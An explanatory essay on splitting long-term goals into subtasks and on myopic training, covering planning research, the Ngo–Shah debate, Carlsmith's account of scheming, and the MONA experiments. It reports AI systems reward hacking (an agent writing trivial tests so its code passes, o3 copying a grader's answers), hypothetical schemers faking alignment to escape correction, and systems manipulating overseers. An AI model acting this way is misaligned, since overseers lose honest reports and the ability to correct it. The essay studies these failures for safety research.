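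Temperatures can even out much faster between neighbouring cubicles than between rooms. Suppose, for illustration, that a difference between cubicles halves every hour and a difference between rooms halves every day. After six hours, less than 2% of the difference between cubicles is left, but 84% of the difference between rooms remains. After a week, less than 1% of the difference between rooms is left.

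Simon concluded that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and that over a long period it depends on them only through their overall state. For example, once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

Simon's conclusion about long periods matters most for a long-term objective. A transport department's spending this week hardly affects the housing department, but its spending over ten years may decide whether there is money for housing. A coordinator can therefore leave most decisions to the departments without following each one, but she still needs something like the thermometers, such as running totals of money, staff and delays, because workers with short horizons won't notice a slow drift in those totals.

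It is hard to say how many real goals have this structure. Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all thinkable ones, but he thought they were common in nature and society. The price of a typical good, for example, depends mostly on the prices of a few others and on broad averages. He noted that consumption is an exception, because consumers buy from almost every industry and so link them all. He gave examples from several sciences but did not count how many systems are nearly decomposable. An open-ended objective such as public health might resemble consumption more than it resembles a nearly decomposable system.

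People also make tasks separable by arranging their surroundings. Agre and Horswill (1997), in *Lifeworld Analysis*, describe how an ordinary kitchen keeps activities apart. Cooks prepare different dishes on different stretches of counter. A screwdriver is free again as soon as the screw is in, while a mixing bowl can stay occupied for an hour, but people usually own several bowls rather than schedule the use of one. When something needs attention, they may hear a signal, such as a kettle's whistle. Agre and Horswill conclude that activities with many interacting parts are rare and usually happen in places designed for them.

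This is the strongest argument for optimism about decomposition, and it fits routine work well. But kitchen arrangements come from a very long period of trial and error. A city building its first metro has no such arrangements to rely on, and some of its steps, such as demolishing a street, are much harder to undo than putting down a screwdriver.

### Subgoals that undo each other

When subtasks are done one after another, finished work also has to stay finished. Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

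Hora's units stay together while he builds the next one. The standard example of a subgoal being undone by work on the next one comes from Sussman's thesis *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), which describes HACKER, a program that improves at solving problems with practice. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which splits naturally into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C".

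Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traces what happens when STRIPS, an early planning program, takes the subgoals in that order:

1. It moves C to the table, to free A.
2. It puts A on B, which achieves the first subgoal.
3. It takes A off again, to free B, which undoes the first subgoal.
4. It puts B on C, which achieves the second subgoal.
5. It puts A on B a second time.

Three moves would have been enough: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. Reversing the subgoals would make the plan even longer, because the program would put B on C while C was still on top of A, and would then have to take both blocks off to free A.

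HACKER records the subgoals it has achieved. When it detects that step 3 would undo one, it tries the subgoals in the other order. That leads to the same kind of conflict, so it allows a subgoal to be undone and produces the same five moves as STRIPS. Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, uses these failures to find a better order. It does the part of the first subgoal that frees A, then the second subgoal, and then the rest of the first, which gives the three-move plan.

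Completing the two subgoals one after the other, in either order, does not produce that plan. A worker told only to get A onto B would have no reason to stop after freeing A, and one told only to get B onto C would have no reason to wait until A is free. Someone who can see both subgoals has to tell the workers when to switch.

With blocks, the penalty is only two extra moves, because every move is reversible. Tate also mentions swapping the contents of two registers, small storage locations in a computer. If the first worker copies the second register into the first, the first register's old contents are lost, and the swap can't be completed unless someone saved them beforehand. Tate still started from the assumption that subgoals don't interact, which he called a very powerful heuristic. He found that a planner generally needs to consider only a few of the possible ways to interleave subgoals.

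### The nearest door

A subtask can also succeed completely and still leave the next subtask with a bad starting point. Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors and reach a goal outside. The near door is 3 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. The far door is 5 steps away, and the goal is 4 steps beyond it. If the designer splits the trip into "leave the room as fast as possible" and "go to the goal", the robot leaves by the near door and takes 13 steps, although it could have taken 9 by using the far door.

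Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, uses a similar maze to distinguish two standards for judging a policy made of subtasks. A policy is recursively optimal if it does each subtask as well as possible by that subtask's own score, given how it does any smaller subtasks inside it. It is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward possible within the given division into subtasks. The 13-step route is recursively optimal and the 9-step route is hierarchically optimal.

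Even the 9-step route might not be the best one overall. If the robot could reach the goal in 6 steps by climbing through a window, but the designer had allowed only doors, no policy within that division would take the shortcut.

Recursive optimality lets a system learn each subtask without reference to what comes before or after it, which gives designers a good reason to settle for it. A robot that has learned to leave a room quickly can use the same skill on any journey. If it has to choose the best exit for each destination, it has more to learn. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) makes the same comparison and points out that a designer can include relevant facts, such as the destination, in a subtask's description.

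Dietterich fixes this by scoring each door according to what happens after the robot goes through it. In the example, the near door gets −10 and the far door −4, so the totals are −3 − 10 = −13 and −5 − 4 = −9. The robot takes the far door, even though it still plans only as far as leaving the room. In short-sighted training, an overseer's approval has to account for later consequences in the same way. But somebody has to supply the −10 and the −4. Dietterich describes a method that guesses such values, solves the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It reaches the hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the whole problem without splitting it.

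Splitting off a subtask loses nothing if the subtask can end in only one way, or if every possible ending is equally good for whoever comes next. Translating a chapter comes close to the second case, because the printer can use any accurate translation. Designing a company's first database does not, because several designs may pass the same tests today but differ greatly in how hard they are to extend five years later.

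Poorly chosen end points can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, which is much worse than a detour. Dietterich describes a version in which the robot can also walk back into the first room, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves. From most places in the second room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back. Its first subtask then sends it out again, and it can repeat this forever, completing a subtask every time it passes through a door.

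### Interactions that only the work reveals

These cases leave a coordinator with two safe ways to split a real goal. She can split it where the subtasks interact weakly, or she can foresee the strong interactions and write them into the instructions, as with the order to change both timetables or the values given to the doors.

Whoever splits a goal has some control over how strongly the subtasks interact, because they choose where to divide it. In *Task Partitioning*, a paper on how firms divide up innovation projects, von Hippel (1990) measures the interdependence of two tasks by the probability that work on one will force new problem-solving in the other. He compares two ways to divide the same work, the design of an aircraft, between two firms. If one firm designs the body and the other the engine, each can do much of its work alone. If one designs the front half of the body and engine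 and the other designs the back half, almost every decision about the shape of one half affects the other.

Familiar work is easier to divide well. An experienced car engineer knows that the top of a piston and the hollow above it together form the combustion chamber, so changing one will almost certainly require changing the other, while the alternator can stay as it is. Von Hippel also imagines two decorators who each design half of the same room. This is absurd if they are inventing a new look, but it works if they are following a hotel chain's fixed formula, because the formula's writer already settled how the halves fit together. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements. The firms he interviewed didn't seem to consider interdependence explicitly when dividing projects, and some divided them by speciality and others by habit.

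Very novel projects are harder to split in advance. Von Hippel says that foreseeing the interactions in such a project would mean predicting the unexpected, so he recommends dividing the work as it proceeds. Someone who wants a faster computer might first compare one very fast processor with many ordinary ones in parallel, and split the work further only after choosing between them. He thinks this carries little risk, because a bad division in one area needn't spoil a good one elsewhere. That is true of a computer with fairly separate components, but less so when one early choice, such as the width of a metro's tunnels, constrains everything after it.

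A planner also can't wait until it knows all the interactions between subtasks, because it might never act. Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, considers a planner that makes separate plans for the parts of a goal and then checks whether one plan will interfere with another. A long enough search may find a conflict if there is one, but if there is none, the planner may never be certain of that. Pollock argues that people sensibly assume their plans are compatible, keep looking for conflicts, and revise the plans when they find one.

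Short subtasks can work for an open-ended objective, but the division has to remain provisional. Von Hippel gives the example of a car project that depends on a very efficient engine. If research shows that the planned engine won't work, the team might find another approach, or it might make the body lighter to save the same amount of fuel. In the second case, the body's designers have to redo work that was correct when they did it. The later such a discovery comes, the more work it wastes, so a coordinator has reason to do the most uncertain parts first and postpone irreversible steps.

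She also depends on the workers to report what they find, and a worker who sees only one piece may not know which discoveries matter. Suppose a crew digging a metro tunnel meets unexpected groundwater and avoids it by moving a station exit forty metres. The move barely affects the crew, which finishes on schedule. But the exit is now across a main road from the bus station that another team is designing. The crew has never seen that team's plans, so it reports only that the tunnel is done.

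## What short-sighted training is, and who supplies the foresight

A robot that plans only as far as the next door can still take the shortest route if someone has scored each door by what lies beyond it. Short-sighted training works the same way, so whoever produces the score must weigh distant results against immediate ones.

### Feedback now, later or in between

Myopic training sets the discount factor γ to 0 in the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so only the immediate reward r₁ counts.

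Suppose a system working for a transit department emails a railway company to ask whether buses may stop outside its station. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 without judging it, then give a high reward two weeks later when the company agrees. The training algorithm passes part of that reward back to the email, which is called credit assignment. Myopic training doesn't pass later rewards back, so the overseer has to judge the email when it is sent.

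Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who criticised myopic training in 2020, calls the middle case semi-myopia. The overseer waits for the company's reply before scoring the email, so the score depends on what actually happened. The algorithm is still myopic because no reward from later steps is passed back to earlier ones.

| | What the overseer has seen when scoring an action | What links the action to later results |
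|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The action and its immediate result | The algorithm, which passes later rewards back |
| Semi-myopic training | The action and what followed | The overseer, looking back |
| Myopic training | The action and the situation | The overseer, predicting |

A step can include several actions. In debate, each AI system makes several arguments before the judge decides, so it plans a few arguments ahead. Ngo still counts debate as myopic because nothing that happens in the world after the verdict affects the reward.

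A trained system has myopic cognition if its reasoning aims only to do well on the present step. It may still reason about the future, just as a forecaster paid for each day's forecast thinks about tomorrow's weather without caring whether it rains. Ngo complained that nobody had specified myopic cognition well, and that proposals for producing it described a myopic training process without showing why the process was necessary.

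### Turning a long-run goal into one-step choices

Suppose a learner can take 1 point now, which ends the task, or wait, getting 0 points now and 5 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the learner sees only the immediate rewards, it compares 1 with 0 and takes the point. If the overseer instead scores the two options 1 and 4.5, the learner waits. It is just as short-sighted in both cases, since it picks whichever action scores higher right now.

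The scores 1 and 4.5 are values of a function that researchers write as Q*. For an action a in a situation s, Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking a and then acting as well as possible. If the action earns r and leads to a new situation s′, then

Q*(s, a) = r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Any objective that someone can write as a discounted sum of rewards has such a function, so in principle a short-sighted learner can pursue any of them without loss.

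But computing Q* can be as hard as achieving the goal. An estimate of a rail line's cost is easy to score because its quality hardly depends on later events. For a city that wants better public transport, the Q* of signing a tunnel contract depends on how people will travel in thirty years and on what the city will want by then.

Q* also assumes that the system will act well afterwards. If the system in the example has only a one in five chance of remembering to collect the 5 points, waiting is worth 0.9 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so it should take the 1 point after all. An overseer therefore has to predict the system's later behaviour as well as the rest of the world.

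Ngo pointed out that the conversion also runs backwards. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

A far-sighted learner that trains on R ends up behaving like a short-sighted learner that trains on M. The far-sighted learner's value for an action is the reward R plus γ times the value of the best next action. If M supplies those values, the added term cancels the term subtracted in R, leaving M(s, a).

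In the example, the overseer approves waiting at 4.5 and collecting at 5. The formula gives a reward of 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 for waiting and 5 for collecting, which are the original rewards. If the overseer wrongly distrusts waiting and approves it at only 0.5, the reward for waiting becomes 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and a far-sighted learner values waiting at −4 + 4.5 = 0.5. Because the conversion preserves the overseer's mistake, the far-sighted learner takes the 1 point, just as the short-sighted learner would.

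Ngo concluded that short-sighted training makes no inherent difference to whether a system plans ahead. If planning helps a far-sighted learner find reward, it also helps a short-sighted learner work out which actions have a high Q*.

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected that the conversion works even for approvals that give no reason to expect danger. If the approval for each action were a random number, the formula would still produce a reward function, but nobody would expect a system that follows random approvals to seek power. Any behaviour is optimal under some reward function, so the existence of one is little evidence of danger. Turner's point is sound, and it shifts the question to how overseers actually decide how much to approve of each action.

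Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence also fails when a system can interfere with its own training. If a system can inflate the reward at some later step, an ordinary learner, unlike a myopic one, has a reason to work toward that step. Ngo doubted that this would matter much, because he thought a system was very unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its training code, and that one which did so deliberately would already have bad intentions. He may have underestimated how easily a system could stumble on a way to interfere. In Thaman's log-file task, OpenAI's o3 needed only two tool calls to find and copy a grader's answers, though copying answers is less serious than rewriting a reward.

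### The price of judging early

Rohin Shah defended the approach against Ngo, and later worked on MONA, a version of short-sighted training that DeepMind tested. Shah granted that approval is a handicap if someone can specify the right reward, because a person has to work out consequences that the system could have worked out itself. He and Ngo disagreed about how large the handicap is and what benefits come with it.

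Ngo's example was AlphaGo. Ordinary training needs only a program that determines who has won a game of Go. Training by approval would have required someone who understood the advantages of each move before the system had learned to play it. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. He thought the overseer should do it, with the system's help, because people can't yet trust the system to choose what they would consider good. Ngo accepted that plans lasting years or decades need predictions under either method. But he expected most training to happen in simulation, where it is easy to follow a plan to its end, and he thought a deployed system could still receive rewards for what it had done a week or a month earlier.

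So the handicap is largest for goals whose results arrive within weeks. It is smaller for a transit plan or a public health programme, where much of the evidence comes too late for either kind of training. Even there, a month of passenger numbers can correct a bad forecast, but they arrive too late for an overseer who scores everything in advance to use.

Shah also suggested semi-myopia, in which the overseer watches a whole run before approving each action in it. Ngo replied that this gives up the protection. If a series of actions fools the overseer into thinking the final result is excellent, the overseer will approve every action, and training will reinforce them all. In the survey example, an overseer who waits for the riders' glowing answers may well approve the rewording that produced them. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over N actions shouldn't wait N actions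 before judging. The overseer gets better evidence by waiting longer, but the system also has more time to corrupt that evidence.

### Approval without prediction

Shah thought they disagreed mainly about whether people can approve an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. He believed they can, and usually do. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they forecast and compare the outcomes first. People rely on habits and rules of thumb, and think through consequences mainly when something is new. He also cited a boat-racing program that went round in circles because its automatic reward favoured doing so. A person watching the boat would have disapproved without calculating anything.

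Ngo replied that such examples involve tasks where people already know what good behaviour looks like. For a novel strategy, nobody knows what the individual actions are worth, so the overseer has to predict where each one leads and judge the predicted result. This amounts to working out a reward and turning it into a Q-value by hand. It would be simpler to judge the actual result.

Each is right about a different kind of work. An overseer doesn't need a forecast to reject a transit plan that depends on lying to residents. But she can't use a rule against lying to decide whether a tram or a bus lane would serve a poor district better, so she has to forecast that. Rules of thumb work well for ruling out actions, but with an open-ended objective, someone must also choose among the many actions that remain.

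### How approval goes wrong

Shah's main argument for myopic training was that small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in reward. A simple reward, such as a point for each berry collected, gives a system a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both lead to more berries. Approval gives it such a reason only if the overseer approves of those actions. Christiano had argued similarly in 2014 that if an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the system will act half-heartedly and someone will soon notice, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake.

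Ngo asked what would happen if the overseer approved actions because they would lead to more berries. More power leads to more berries, so the system would learn to gain power after all. Shah answered that an overseer who sees the system trying to take over the world will disapprove. Ngo replied that an overseer who notices this can also penalise the attempt with an ordinary reward.

Turner thought a dangerous plan would be hard to carry out under approval because many nearly independent judgments would all have to favour it. Ngo denied that the judgments are independent, since the overseer bases each one on the same expected outcome. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten approvals, and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly giving each one. The plan has a one in ten billion chance of getting through if the errors are independent, but a 10% chance if they all come from the same false belief.

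Abram Demski, also a safety researcher, drew a similar conclusion from the exchange. He wanted "myopic training" to mean optimization in which small errors in the score are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome, and he noted that whether this holds depends on how errors spread. For example, a wrong conclusion about what people value could affect many later answers.

Ngo's best example of a shared error concerns a system that writes novels one paragraph at a time, a limit its designers set so that it can't manipulate anyone. The system plans a bestseller that contains propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, including the propaganda, and the prediction may persuade her. If it does, she rates the opening slightly too highly. Ngo argued that if she can't predict the book in enough detail to be persuaded, she also can't judge whether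 the opening suits it. He thought engineering would need even more detailed predictions, since an overseer who approves a bolt for a rocket has to know months ahead where it will go.

The example assumes that predicting a manipulative text persuades people about as well as reading it. That seems doubtful when the overseer can say "the last third turns into propaganda" and stop there. Ngo answered that she would still have to work out whether the propaganda helped make the book a bestseller. That is true if she cares only about sales, but she doesn't need to work it out if she can refuse to approve propaganda however well it sells. This supports Shah's claim that approval can include more than a forecast.

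Approval can also fail when the overseer's scores rank actions correctly but don't indicate how bad a mistake would be. Christiano described a system that estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and assumes that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always scores the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected score of 0.99, so the system drives across. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected score falls to 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, and the system takes a detour.

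### An overseer who stays ahead

Shah's defence depends on the overseer being more capable than the system in training. He conceded that if the system is more capable, its designers are relying on it to generalise well from the feedback of an overseer it could outwit, and myopic training should be little or no better than ordinary training. In Christiano's version of this limit, an approval-directed system takes an action only if both it and the overseer think the action is good, so the weaker judge determines the quality of its decisions.

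If a system plans better than people do, a human overseer needs help to stay more capable than it. Shah's answer was amplification and debate, in which AI systems provide that help. In a debate, one AI system and the judge together oversee the other system. The aided overseer is more capable than the trainee but too slow to do the work itself, so the trainee is still needed. Shah added that the trainee could find strategies nobody had thought of, provided the overseer would have found them with enough time.

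Ngo considered amplification important but asked why such a capable overseer should produce approval for a myopic learner instead of rewards for an ordinary one. Shah replied that turning approval into rewards would be inefficient, because approval already identifies which action deserves the credit and the learner would have to work that out again. Ngo agreed that a mechanical conversion would only make training worse. He wanted a version in which the overseer could later notice that an early judgment was wrong and correct it with an extra reward. He thought settling the dispute would depend on what happens inside amplification.

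### Imitation, where nobody judges the act

Evan Hubinger, another participant, offered a counterexample to Ngo's claim that an overseer must predict the consequences of the system's actions. In imitation, the overseer answers the question herself, and training scores the system by how close its answer is to hers. If she recommends a bus lane and the system recommends a tram, the system loses points because the answers differ, and nobody has to predict how a tram would affect the city. A manipulative answer's power to persuade her doesn't raise its score, because she never evaluates it.

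Ngo called this a reasonable point but didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods. Demski questioned whether the word "myopic" means much here, since short-sighted imitation of a far-sighted planner produces a far-sighted planner's actions. He therefore found little reassurance in the label alone. Hubinger replied that a short-sighted imitator and a far-sighted system could still differ internally. A true imitator copies the overseer's quirks even when they serve no purpose, while a system that tries to reduce its total error over many rounds might give simpler answers now so that later ones are easier to match.

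Imitation still requires foresight from the overseer. She has to think about what a bus lane would do before she recommends one, but she no longer has to foresee the effects of proposals she would never have made. She also gives up any chance of learning from a proposal better than her own.

### Which steps training really covers

Ngo, Shah and Demski agreed that myopic training is unlikely to produce myopic cognition by itself. If approval depends on long-term effects, a system that reasons about those effects will predict approval better, and training will favour that reasoning. The score does not ensure that the system reasons about distant effects only to do well on the present step.

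Designers can also easily misjudge how short-sighted a training process is. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit the designer finds natural, such as one game of chess or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly penalises a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. A designer may wrongly believe that the two are the same.

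Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of this. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the reward at the present step by half a point and lowers it at the next step by a full point. With a discount of 0, a learner should defect every time. Learners that used a plain policy gradient, a method that adjusts behaviour directly towards higher reward, almost always did. But learners that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. They had tried cooperation mostly during stretches when they were already cooperating, so its average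 reward looked higher than it should have.

Far-sighted behaviour also appeared when Krueger and colleagues trained a population of short-sighted learners and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection improved predictions of what users would click, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices, largely fixed the problem in the small tests but failed in the recommender. These are toy systems, and the plain method behaved as intended. Still, they show that a discount of 0 doesn't by itself determine what a training process encourages, particularly when developers also select among finished models.

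A similar bargain can arise from reasoning alone. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post Hubinger co-wrote, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from it in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. But an agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does may conclude that if it refrains, its predecessor did too, which leaves it 9 points better off than if both had pressed. Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain by pressing, so it acts as if it were protecting the future even though it cares only about the present.

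### Language models and the next word

Language models look like a natural test case, but their training isn't strictly short-sighted. Most of it consists of predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) observes that this seems to suggest the models are short-sighted. However, a transformer, the usual design for these models, reuses its calculations at one token when it predicts later ones. Training to reduce an error on a later token therefore also adjusts the earlier calculations, so the model can learn to prepare in advance.

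Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, blocked that influence, so that each calculation served only its own token. They call the resulting loss of performance the myopia gap. They tested it on an artificial task designed to reward preparation, where always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. Ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26 and so learned almost nothing useful. On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 lost little from myopic training. The calculations that helped with the next token mostly helped with later ones too. Preparation mattered more in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

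This is the closest thing to evidence that truly myopic training limits what happens inside a system. But the experiment scored each prediction only on its own accuracy, not on how useful the token would be later. Approval for later usefulness is what gives a myopically trained system a reason to think ahead.

Researchers later looked for plans inside trained models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the smallest ones always produced "a". The researchers found components in the models that represented "accountant" before the model wrote it. Switching these components off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a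 model had failed made "an" much more likely.

The models rarely planned further ahead. The larger ones could often rhyme the second line of a couplet, but they seldom shaped the line in advance to suit the rhyme, something Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had done in earlier work. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion had plan-like information at a line break but relied on the last word instead of using it. Information about the future inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to plan.

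The models in these studies are well behind those of late 2026, and the planning that Hanna and Ameisen measured increased with model size. But the results cover only a few words of text. They show that a system can look ahead to get the current word right, but they don't show whether any system gives weight to what happens after its answer.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Carlsmith calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it concerns events after the period that training directly gives the system a reason to care about. A system trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want coins only within those ten minutes, or to want coins for all time. Both goals can produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward during training.

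One reason to expect the longer goal is that goals don't normally come with a time limit. A system given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may have the goal of getting the problem solved, however long that takes, and limiting the goal to those five minutes would take extra training. But training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces immediate reward. If the system spends its five minutes writing an open letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets a bad score.

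Designers can use this by offering the coin collector a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalising it for waiting. *Scheming AIs* warns that the method works best before the system understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a system that wants coins for all time may take the coins now to avoid being changed, and pursue its real goal when nobody can correct it. Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer, but does not treat its appearance as certain.

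Training with short steps can still produce a system with long-term aims if assessors approve actions for how well they seem to serve a long-run objective. Suppose a company wants an AI system to maximise profit over many years. Waiting a year for each round of feedback would be too slow, so the company rewards actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. The system might learn to pursue its assessors' approval, or it might learn to pursue long-term profit for its own sake, which some developers might want. If the assessors predicted perfectly, their early scores would match the ones they would have given after seeing the results, so training would push the system just as if they had waited.

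Real assessors predict imperfectly, and Carlsmith thinks this makes it harder to control which long-term aim the system acquires. Assessors may be able to tell that a decision will probably help the company over three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of damage elsewhere. A reward given after three years could distinguish decisions that did such damage from those that didn't. A transit department would have the same trouble telling apart a system that wanted good public transport and one that wanted the department to control as much of the city's budget as possible. In the first year, both might recommend the same surveys, staff and contracts, and an overseer who judged each step on its merits would give them the same scores.

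## MONA: a tested form of short-sighted training

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) combines short-sighted training with an overseer's far-sighted approval. Farquhar and colleagues published it in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, with experiments comparing it to ordinary reinforcement learning. Ngo and Shah had argued about short-sighted training mostly from thought experiments, while the MONA experiments show what some short-sighted agents learn when a reward has a known flaw.

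### What changes in the objective

An agent in situation s takes action a, earns an immediate reward r(s, a) and ends up in situation s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

r(s, a) + v(s′)

where v(s′) is the total reward, discounted if the designers wish, that the agent can expect from s′ onwards. Nobody has to write v down. The training algorithm estimates it from the rewards that earlier attempts collected, so a trick that pays off ten steps later raises v even if no designer ever thought of it.

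Purely myopic training drops the second term. MONA puts a different one in its place:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A is the overseer's approval of the action. In practice she can give one score that covers both terms.

The two sums look alike, so the method depends on a rule about where A comes from. Approval must not depend on what the overseer observes after the action. She may read the agent's explanation of its plan, consult another AI model or commission a research project that takes months. She must not wait to see whether the plan worked, or use step-by-step scores worked out from results. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah allowed a small exception for agents that operate a computer. The overseer could see the screen that appears right after a click, which he thought was safe and would prevent some silly mistakes.

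Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain itself can make single-step reward hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation is another way to earn an undeserved score.

### One-step and multi-step hacks

A programming task can allow both single-step and multi-step hacks. An agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. If the agent can see the tests, it can use a single-step hack and write a program that only returns a stored answer for each test input. If it also writes the tests, it can first write very easy ones and then write a program that does almost nothing. This hack needs both steps, because writing easy tests earns no extra reward in itself and the useless program would fail proper tests.

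MONA removes the incentive to write easy tests, because the reward for passing them comes one step later and isn't used to train the test-writing step. It does not stop the chain of special cases, which designers have to prevent by other means.

### What the agent has reason to influence

The claim about incentives has a short proof. Farquhar and colleagues draw the training process as a diagram, with arrows from each action, situation and reward to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a score that counts for the action.

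In ordinary training, an action affects the current situation, which affects the next one, and so on to the end of the run. Every reward along the way counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later situations and rewards. With MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. The theorem is that a MONA agent choosing an action at step i has an incentive to control the situation, reward and approval at that step, but no later situation or reward.

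For example, the bus-route agent could benefit from rewording its survey only through later survey results. MONA doesn't reward an agent for those results, so the agent gains nothing from rewording unless the overseer approves of the rewording itself.

But the agent still has an incentive to control her approval, and it can gain by making a bad plan sound good to her now. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates. An agent without an incentive to prepare a hack may still prepare one by accident if the first step happens to score well.

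Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that such accidents are rare, or even that a longer horizon always brings more reward. In a small counterexample, an agent chooses between two paths with three rewards each:

| | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 for the upper path with −1 for the lower and takes the upper. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, which is disastrous. An agent that looks all the way to the end takes the upper path again. Such cases may be rare in real tasks, but any general guarantee would need an assumption that excludes them. The researchers found no set of assumptions that satisfied them.

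### An agent that writes its own tests

The main coding experiment imitates a situation in which a developer can't measure success without the agent's help. It used Gemini 1.5 Flash on short programming problems written in plain English. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but wasn't told to check how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the model wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

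Farquhar and colleagues used the same scores in ordinary training and MONA. The only difference was that ordinary training passed reward from the program back to the tests. They trained each version with ten random seeds on 649 problems and kept 500 others for evaluation.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test was the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same value. The MONA agent sorted the list. The ordinary agent finished with the higher measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on good tests that neither had seen.

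The two agents wrote different tests before the hack was obvious. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents could mostly solve such problems, but the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

It isn't obvious why the MONA agent kept writing good tests. If the first score depends only on correctness, ten copies of an easy test earn as much as ten thorough ones. Filan raised this problem in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 interview with one of MONA's developers. Lindner answered that the model isn't inclined to write trivial tests to begin with, and that MONA doesn't push it towards them. He also suspected that the scoring model slightly favoured thorough tests without being told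 to. His team hadn't tried scoring correctness alone.

Lindner thought this made the scoring more realistic, since a human judge would also find ten identical tests odd. That is fair, but it narrows the result. The approver seems to have rated the hack's first step slightly lower than honest work, and ordinary training led to the hack anyway, while MONA did not. When the first step of a hack looks as good as honest work, MONA favors neither, and the choice depends on the model's existing habits.

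The overseer was also stronger than the agent. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling the agent to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They did not handicap the scoring model. Shah's defence of short-sighted training requires an overseer who stays ahead of the agent, as this one did. In the discussion of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of the developers thought a weaker scorer would probably also have worked, because judging a single test is easy. That would be worth checking, since people will need MONA most when they are weaker than the agent.

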